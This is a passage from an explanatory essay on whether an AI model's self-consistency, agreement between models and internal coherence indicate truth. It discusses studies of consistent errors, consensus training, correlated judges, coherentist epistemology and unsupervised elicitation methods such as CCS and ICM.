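
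The exact count depends on the definition, which excludes an error if even one of the 15 samples gives a different answer. A wrong answer that the model gives 95% of the time would therefore be counted only 46% of the time. The low temperature raises the count, because it favours answers that were already probable. If a model chooses between two one-word answers with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, the probabilities at temperature 0.5 are 94% and 6%. The chance of getting the first answer 15 times in a row rises from 4% to 40%. The total can also stay steady while the errors in it change, since a larger model may correct some of a smaller model's consistent errors and make new ones on questions where the smaller model guessed.

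Tan and colleagues then tested four ways of detecting errors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters:

- the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer
- the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was true
- semantic entropy, which measures how widely repeated answers differ in meaning
- a probe, which is a small program trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right

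They tested each method on equal numbers of the two kinds of error, mixed with right answers. The table shows the AUC, the chance that a right answer scores better than a wrong one, averaged over the four models and both sets of questions. The probes in the table were trained on one set of questions and tested on the other.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Word probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
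| Asking the model | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe plus a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here because Tan and colleagues picked out errors on which every sample agreed. Some right answers vary a little, so by this measure the errors look more trustworthy. The other rows are more informative, because the definition of these errors didn't force those methods to do worse. Even the probe, which doesn't use repeated answers, did worse at telling self-consistent errors from right answers.

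For the last row, they had a second model read the question and the first model's answer, trained another probe on the second model's internal activity, and combined the two probes' scores. A larger second model from a different series helped most. For Qwen2.5-7B on the science questions, the original probe had an AUC of 0.825, the probe on Llama 3.1 70B had 0.874, and the two together had 0.879, so most of the gain came from using a bigger model rather than from combining scores. But combining scores can help even when the second probe is less accurate than the original. When the second model had only 3 billion parameters, its probe had an AUC of 0.813, and the combination had 0.845.

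Most users can't use a probe, because it needs training questions with known answers and access to the model's internal activity, which companies that sell access to their models usually keep private.

### Results on stronger models

The models in that study are small and old by now, and later results on stronger ones are mixed.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs by participants in a graduate computer science course. In one comparison, 18 of them asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, the same difficult science questions 50 times each. Count an answer as passing if at least 80% of the samples agree on it. Ding's figures then imply these pass rates:

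| Model | Majority answer right | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Probability right after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 76% | 47% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 83% | 71% | 52% |

The larger model agreed with itself more often but was no more accurate, so passing the consistency test gave the user almost no information about whether its answers were true. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 of the questions with recorded versions of both models. They were equally accurate, and GPT-4.1 was again more consistent. An exploratory check on three Claude models, up to Opus 4.7, found similar overconfidence in the strongest one.

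But higher accuracy doesn't have to weaken the test. In another of Ding's comparisons, telling GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step raised the accuracy of its majority answers from 52% to 58%, and the accuracy of the answers that passed from 61% to 72%.

In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) found that how well consistency tests work on stronger models depends on the questions. On TriviaQA, the best consistency measure had an AUC of 0.81 for Llama 3 8B but only about 0.65 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On PopQA, which asks about famous and obscure people and things, the order reversed, with 0.67 for Llama and 0.77 and 0.79 for the other two. Even so, some errors about obscure people were consistent and confident. For example, a model asked for an obscure person's occupation may keep giving a common answer such as "politician".

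Wu and colleagues report a contrary trend. Their test, which adds an irrelevant sentence before the question, generally predicted correctness better for larger Llama and Mistral models than for smaller ones. They suggest that the test is most useful once a model is capable enough to give stable answers. This is compatible with Tan and colleagues' result. If a small model's right answers pass the test 50% of the time and its wrong ones 20%, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 2.5. If those rates rise to 90% and 30% in a larger model, the ratio rises to 3, even though wrong answers have become more stable. The test weakens only when the pass rate of wrong answers grows by a larger factor than that of right ones. This is more likely with strong models than weak ones, because a strong model's right answers may already pass nearly every time, which leaves their pass rate little room to grow.

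Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, advise caution about picking the most consistent model. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to produce something with a certain property and then judge whether it had that property. For example, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" was correct, and then answer it. Models that were more consistent on these tasks also repeated more medical mistakes from a list that doctors had checked, even after adjusting for their scores on a medical exam. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect consistency, a score 0.2 higher was associated with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

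The result came from only ten models, and much of it depended on one of the twelve tests, in which a model had to write a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then recognize it as such. A model that tends to approve everything could also score well on some of the tests without understanding anything. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept didn't predict the number of mistakes on that concept.

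### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can also train a model directly to be more consistent. In one method, test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers a question many times, and the training program rewards the answers that match the majority. Nobody has to know the right answer, which makes the method attractive for problems whose answers people can't check.

Suppose a model answers every question one way 60% of the time and another way 40% of the time. The more common answer is right on 70% of questions, and the other answer is right on the rest. A single answer is therefore right 54% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). If training makes the model always give the more common answer, a single answer is right 70% of the time, but the user could have reached the same 70% before training by asking many times and taking the majority answer. After training, every answer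 passes the consistency test, whether right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is 1.

In this example, training never changes which answer is most common. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when the majority answer is wrong, each round of rewards makes it more common in the next. The share of questions with a wrong majority also rises sharply with difficulty, so the method is riskiest on hard questions, where people most need help. Developers sometimes add a term that keeps the model producing different answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that if this term treats all answers alike, it can keep the right answer among the samples but can't move it ahead of a wrong answer that is already the most common.

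Experiments show that a model's answers can become more consistent without a matching gain in accuracy. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B was trained on problems from a mathematics competition. Agreement among its answers rose much faster when training rewarded the majority answer than when it rewarded the correct one. Agreement soon reached its ceiling, and accuracy then levelled off too. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) reports five runs in which a model trained on its own consensus answers. On kinds of problem not in the training, its accuracy when given a single version of each problem fell in every run, by 8 to 19 percentage points. On the kinds it had trained on, agreement became a worse guide to which answers were right. Earlier work by Kaya and colleagues found gains on nine benchmarks, so training on consensus answers doesn't always do harm.

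After long training, the model can end up giving the same answer to every problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes this to habits that affect all answers, such as a preference for a certain number. Rewards from every problem reinforce such a habit, while what the model learns about one problem is reinforced only by rewards from that problem.

One remedy is to let something other than the model affect the vote. For example, the *Tool Verification* method checks answers with an outside tool and gives more weight to those the tool confirms.

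### Asking a different model

The usual advice for catching mistakes that a model repeats consistently is to ask a different model. This works well only if the models' errors are independent, but companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models may learn the same mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.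 In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

These figures leave out how often two models are wrong about the same question in the first place. Suppose two models are each right about 80% of a set of four-option questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions. The table shows how much their agreement is worth under that assumption and if both are wrong on 12%:

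| Both models wrong | Same wrong option when both are wrong | Probability that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 33% | 98% |
| 4% | 60% | 96% |
| 12% | 60% | 91% |
| 12% | 87% | 87% |

Agreement raises the probability that an answer is correct from 80% in every row, but the agreed answers in the last row contain six times as many errors as those in the first.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. On the Colombian law questions, the majority answer from 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user who only sees the votes can't tell which model was right.

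Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors in much newer models. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better, on 400 pairs with a known correct choice. The three judges were right 92% of the time on average, but they made the same errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always err together. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an effective number of judges:

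effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

The majority of three judges was right 93% of the time, hardly better than one judge. It would have been right 98% of the time if their errors had been independent.

The correlation also reduces the value of a second opinion. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, the chance that both are wrong is 0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92, or 4.8%, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. The second judge's agreement then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, instead of 11.5. The table applies the same calculation to a small open model as the second judge. In the study, such models were right only 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of the stronger models.

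| Second judge | How often the judges disagree | First judge right if they agree | First judge right if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, independent | 15% | 99% | 50% |
| Equally good, from another company | 6% | 95% | 50% |
| Small open model | 35% | 94% | 87% |

Agreement from a much weaker judge is almost as good evidence as agreement from a strong one, because the weaker judge makes different mistakes, but its disagreement is much weaker evidence because it is usually the one that is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found the same trade-off in larger groups. Adding five small models to six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote of all eleven was 91.5% accurate, slightly below the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok.

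Choosing a model from another company isn't a reliable way to get different mistakes. On the same pairs, strong models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, and three Gemini models had 0.40. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better sign of difference by compressing the texts of 38 models in pairs, as a computer compresses a file. Two texts take up less space together when they have many patterns in common. After a correction for how often each character occurs, the pairs with the least in common still shared more errors than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167, on a scale where 0 is chance). Similarity in the meaning of the models' answers made almost no difference by itself.

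Two other results are more encouraging. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' higher figures, which cover only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues also counted those that the larger model answered correctly or inconsistently. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between models could identify good reasoning better than programs trained to grade each step. The study examined six science problems on which four models agreed on an answer that was marked wrong against the official solution. In two, the models were right and the grading program had misread the format. In another, all four gave an energy per mole when the official answer was the same quantity per gram, which shows that a shared convention,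 like a shared mistake, can lead models to agree on an answer other than the one the user needs.

On questions where the consistency test works poorly, using a second model to judge the answers may work no better. In Chauhan's trivia results for GPT-4o, the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an AUC of 0.65, the same as the best consistency measure.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of questions with trusted answers to measure how accurate the models are and which mistakes they share. But the better the models are, the larger this set has to be. If a model is right 95% of the time, 100 questions will produce only about five errors. If four of those five pass a consistency test, the true pass rate of its wrong answers could plausibly be from 28% to 99%. If there are 1,000 questions and 40 of 50 errors pass, the range narrows to 66% to 90%.

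## Whether a mistaken source can be coherent throughout

An AI model can give the same wrong answer every time someone asks, and its other answers may all fit that mistake. Philosophers have long worried that a whole system of beliefs could be consistently wrong in this way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions of the worry. The isolation objection is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so it can't show whether any of them match the world. One example is Magic Feldman, who has a basketball player's beliefs but a philosopher's experiences. The alternative-systems objection is that every coherent system has equally coherent alternatives that contradict it.

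### Counting the consistent answer sheets

Counting makes the second objection exact. Suppose a source answers n yes-or-no questions that are logically independent, so that answering some of them never settles another. There are 2ⁿ consistent sets of answers (1,048,576 for 20 questions), and only one is entirely true. If someone checks k of the answers by other means, 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ sets still match the checked answers. Checking ten of the 20 answers leaves 1,024 sets, and only checking all 20 leaves one.

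Most real questions are connected, which makes each check more useful. Suppose we ask a source which person is older in each pair among five people. These ten questions have 1,024 possible answer sheets, but only 120 are consistent, one for each way of ordering the five people by age. Four checks can settle all ten answers if they show that Anna is older than Ben, Ben is older than Carl, Carl is older than Dana, and Dana is older than Eve. Without any checks, though, we can't tell which of the 120 consistent sheets is true, and the other 119 are false.

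The remaining sheets aren't necessarily equally probable. Someone who has seen the five birth certificates will probably produce the true sheet, but the juror can't learn from a sheet's consistency that whoever produced it had seen them.

### A coherent calculation of the Earth's age

A careful reasoner can arrive at a false but consistent account from a single false premise. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated the age of the Earth from the way it loses heat. He assumed that it had started as molten rock and had been cooling ever since by conduction, in which heat passes from each piece of rock to the next. Miners knew that rock gets hotter with depth. In a younger Earth, the temperature near the surface should rise more steeply. Kelvin's mathematics gives:

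age = T² / (π × κ × G²)

T is the starting temperature, G is how much the temperature rises per foot of depth, and κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. Kelvin used 7,000°F, 1°F for every 50 feet, and 400 square feet a year. These values give about 98 million years, and he allowed a range of 20 to 400 million because the measurements were uncertain. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

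Kelvin's mathematics was correct, but he falsely assumed that heat moves through the whole Earth only by conduction. Rock deep in the Earth flows slowly and carries heat towards the surface, so the temperature near the surface can still rise steeply with depth after billions of years. Kelvin's former assistant John Perry pointed out in 1895 that the Earth could be two or three billion years old if heat moved more easily inside it.

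Other calculations seemed to confirm Kelvin's. He estimated that the sun had probably not shone on the Earth for as long as 100 million years, since he knew of no source of energy that could last longer. In 1899 the Irish geologist John Joly calculated from the salt in the sea that the oceans were 80 to 90 million years old. But the sun runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody had discovered yet, and the sea loses salt as well as gaining it. So three calculations from different evidence agreed, and all were wrong. Darwin had thought that evolution needed more time, but a physicist could easily have concluded that Darwin should revise his view. In 1907 the American chemist Bertram Boltwood used the decay of uranium to date some rocks at up to 2.2 billion years.

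### BonJour's long-run argument

Kelvin was wrong about one subject but right about mines, thermometers and much else. Some philosophers have argued that a coherent believer can't be wrong about nearly everything.

BonJour's argument in his 1985 book depends on observations that the believer doesn't choose. New perceptual beliefs keep arriving, and any of them could contradict the believer's system of beliefs. If the system stays coherent over the long run while including them, its coherence needs an explanation. BonJour thought the best explanation was that the world causes the observations and that the system roughly describes the world.

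The argument is strong when a false system would probably have run into trouble. Suppose each new observation has a 10% chance of contradicting a false system and never contradicts a true one. A false system would then survive 50 observations only 0.5% of the time, so survival has a likelihood ratio of about 194. But people often explain away observations that don't fit. If they manage this nine times out of ten, a false system survives 61% of the time, and the ratio drops to 1.7. (These figures are invented.)

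A more basic objection is that some false systems of belief would never conflict with experience. If a demon feeds someone exactly the experiences that the real world would have caused, no observation will contradict her beliefs. BonJour replied that such a demon is improbable from the start, because the hypothesis requires a demon with this very specific wish. It is hard to see how anyone could know this probability before having any trustworthy experience. BonJour later gave up the claim that a coherentist can secure contact with the world.

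A long record of risky predictions that came true is still good evidence for a theory if we already accept that the observations come from outside. But BonJour didn't say how long the record had to be, and Kelvin's mistaken estimate of the Earth's age lasted about 40 years.

### Davidson on why most beliefs are true

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983) that beliefs are by their nature mostly true. If a stranger says "plim" whenever it starts to rain, an interpreter learning his language will take the word to mean rain. If she assumed instead that he was usually wrong about his surroundings, she couldn't work out what he meant. Davidson thought this was more than a practical difficulty. He argued that in the simplest cases a belief is about rain because rain normally causes it, so someone's beliefs can't be mostly false and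 still be about the things we take them to be about.

The interpreter and the stranger might share the same mistakes. Davidson answered this objection by imagining an interpreter who knows everything. She would have to use the same method, so she would find that the stranger agreed with her about most things. Since she is never wrong, the stranger would be right about those things.

The philosophers Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected in 1985 that this interpreter may not exist. What she would find if she existed doesn't show that people are mostly right in a world without her. Another problem is that beliefs can keep their meaning after their causes change. Someone who lived normally until last night, but whose brain now gets all its signals from a computer, still means rain by "rain", even though most of her new beliefs about her surroundings are false.

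Davidson's argument makes it hard to imagine someone who has always been wrong about everything, but it allows plenty of error about one subject. Such error may even require true beliefs in the background, since Kelvin couldn't have been wrong about the Earth's age without knowing enough about the Earth to think about it. The argument is also about beliefs, not reports, so a witness whose beliefs are mostly true may still lie about who robbed the shop.

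### Thagard on deepening explanations

Thagard, whose principles of explanatory coherence give observations some weight of their own, argued in 2007 that the right kind of coherence leads to approximate truth. A theory has to broaden over time by explaining more facts. It also has to deepen, as scientists find the mechanisms that make it work and then the mechanisms beneath those. The germ theory of disease came to cover more and more diseases, and biologists then found out how bacteria damage cells and which molecules are involved.

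The main objection is that scientists have also deepened theories with mechanisms that don't exist. Many nineteenth-century physicists explained light as waves in an invisible material called the ether, and some built detailed mechanical models of it. The ether doesn't exist, although many of the equations for the waves are still in use. Thagard can point out that he claimed only approximate truth, but a physicist in 1880 couldn't have known which part of the theory would survive.

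Deepening a theory is good evidence for it when doing so opens up new ways for the theory to fail. Germ theory, for example, would have failed if microscopes and chemistry had shown that the supposed germs were harmless. Even then, the evidence may support a general law without supporting a particular use of it. Physicists found the mechanism behind conduction in the motion of atoms and electrons, and the law of conduction Kelvin used is still correct, but it doesn't describe how most of the Earth loses heat.

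### Looking for an AI's beliefs by consistency

Some researchers have tried to use coherence to find out what an AI model takes to be true, as opposed to what it writes. A model that imitates human text may repeat a common misconception even if it has also learned the right answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore looked at models' internal activity instead of their output. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

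1. Turn each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Give each statement to the model and record its internal activity as a list of numbers.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" lists from each "Yes" list, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the difference that comes from the last word alone.
4. Train a probe to turn each list into a probability that the statement is true.

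Nobody gives the probe any right answers. Training only minimizes this loss, averaged over all the questions:

loss = (p(Yes) + p(No) − 1)² + (the smaller of p(Yes) and p(No))²

The first part penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second part penalizes hedging, since a probe that always gave 50% would otherwise have a perfect score.

| p(Yes) | p(No) | First part | Second part | Loss |
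|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for a general lean towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7%. When the text before a question contained wrong answers, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model stayed above 80%.

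The loss doesn't specify which of the probe's two answers means "true", so Burns and colleagues tried both readings and reported the better one. In principle, questions joined by "and" could settle this, because swapping true and false everywhere makes "and" behave like "or".

### Other features that pass the same test

The last two rows of the table show a bigger problem. A probe gets a perfect loss on a question by answering either yes or no with certainty, so there are 2ⁿ ways to get a perfect loss on n questions, one for each consistent answer sheet. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that every way of sorting the questions into two groups corresponds to a probe with a perfect loss. The proof doesn't show which probe training will find, and a simple probe can't produce every possible sorting.

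In their experiments, the training often found the wrong one. They took film reviews that the model had to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Many of the CCS probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word, and their accuracy at classifying sentiment fell to chance. When the prompt instead said what a character called Alice thought of the film, the probes tracked her opinion instead of the reviewer's. Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes may only have been detecting whether two words in the prompt matched.

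A third experiment avoided that problem. Alice answered example questions about the topics of texts, and she always got companies wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes then gave wrong answers about companies on new questions that Alice had not answered, but did well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

The consistency rule may have contributed little to the success of CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS gave similar answers to principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most and ignores consistency. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the statements, and that CCS relies on the next most prominent one being truth.

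*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) proposes testing more relations by extending the loss from a claim and its negation to many related claims, each in several wordings. This would probably rule out "Banana" and "Shed", which don't follow any logic. But Farquhar and colleagues expect that a model that predicts internet text will also represent what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe. A well-read astrologer's beliefs about the planets can be as consistent as an astronomer's, so testing more relations wouldn't necessarily tell them apart.

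### Internal coherence maximization

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), a method from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, adds a kind of mutual support to consistency. A program has to label a large set of claims as true or false without any right answers. It gives each complete set of labels two scores:

- Mutual predictability: hide one label, show the model all the others, and take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. Do this for every label and add up the results.
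- Inconsistency: count the pairs of labels that contradict each other, such as two different answers to the same sum that are both labelled true.

The total is:

score = α × mutual predictability − inconsistency

The number α sets how much predictability counts. Since 2,560 claims allow 2²⁵⁶⁰ sets of labels, the program can't try them all. It starts with about eight random labels, then adds or changes one at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps a change that raises the score and sometimes one that lowers it, which helps it escape a poor start. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

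The table compares the accuracy of Llama 3 models trained on ICM's labels with that of models trained on labels from people or from the benchmark's answer key. The last column gives the best result for CCS:

| Task | ICM's labels | Other labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school maths | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) | 63.0% |
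| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (people) | 53.0% |

Wen and colleagues also tested a task on which models are much better than people, guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post. People were right 60% of the time, and a model trained on ICM's labels was right about 80% of the time. They also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored about as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, but it did better at chat and safety and worse at maths and code. Another AI model gave these scores, so they measure that model's preferences and don't directly measure truth.

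ICM can only find a concept that is already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this preference, and ICM did no better than chance.

The logical checks also contributed less than the method's name suggests. Removing the checks made the results only moderately worse on the misconceptions. They were essential for the choice between replies, because without them the program almost always gave every claim the same label, which is perfectly predictable but useless. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability accounts for most of the method's success.

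### Follow-ups in 2026

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods of this kind on harder data in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They replaced ICM with a method that needs less compute and labels examples repeatedly, using its previous labels as a guide. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had compared simple methods like this one with ICM in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, and Canavan and colleagues report that its labels were about as accurate as ICM's.

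In one test, the methods were used to label political statements as factually correct or incorrect. Nearly all of them, including the replacement for ICM, gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In another test, which mixed maths problems with political value judgments that have no agreed answer, the methods assigned about as much confidence to the value judgments as to the maths. These tests used Llama 3.1 models, so newer models might do better. But Canavan and colleagues warn that when nobody has the right answers, a method can fail without anyone noticing.

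Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to maths problems and for wrong but convincing ones, then had a tiny model judge them. When the tiny model rated the solutions one by one, it gave the wrong ones higher probabilities. But the honest solutions to related problems made one another more predictable, so a score based on this mutual predictability favoured them. They had asked GPT-5 to make its wrong solutions convincing, though, and a liar who also tried to make them fit together might do better.

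Too much coherence can also make answers worse. In another experiment, a small model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 maths problems based on its other answers. In the best setting, its accuracy rose from 25% to an average peak of 46%, then fell to 36% by the last round. A user who didn't have the right answers couldn't tell exactly when to stop the revisions.

### Why these methods can work

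Qiu and colleagues offer an explanation of why a model can improve without anyone telling it the right answers. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to all of them together. In their example, a model assigns a 30% chance to someone using mayonnaise on both burgers and chips, and a 17.5% chance to each of four other combinations, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on chips. Considered separately, mustard is tied with "other" as the most probable sauce for burgers, at 35%, and ketchup also has a 35% chance for chips, but the most coherent answer is mayonnaise on both.

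The model learned these probabilities from text, and many of the people who wrote the text had seen what others put on their burgers. So the model already had information from outside before the search for coherence began. It gives some of the 2ⁿ answer sheets a higher probability than others, and the search looks for the sheet with the highest. The search will find the true answers to maths problems if they form the strongest pattern the model has learned, but it will find political leaning instead if that pattern is stronger.

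Qiu and colleagues prove that starting from probabilities close to the real ones gives the best worst-case guarantee of a certain kind when some right answers are available. They only conjecture that maximizing coherence alone usually works as well. But the explanation also accounts for the failure with the poems, since nothing in the model's training text indicated that good poems mention the sun.

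It also suggests how a few outside checks could help. Suppose the true answers form one of 1,000 patterns a model has learned. If each checked answer rules out half of the remaining patterns, about ten checks are enough to find the right one, however many questions there are. Canavan and colleagues tried something similar by training probes partly on easy questions with known answers. This sometimes helped, but not reliably.

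The checks have to cover questions on which the truth differs from what well-informed people believe. A model may have learned both patterns, and they lead to the same answer on almost every question that people can check. In 1890, comparing a model's answers with what physicists knew about heat couldn't have shown whether it had learned the Earth's actual age or only Kelvin's estimate.
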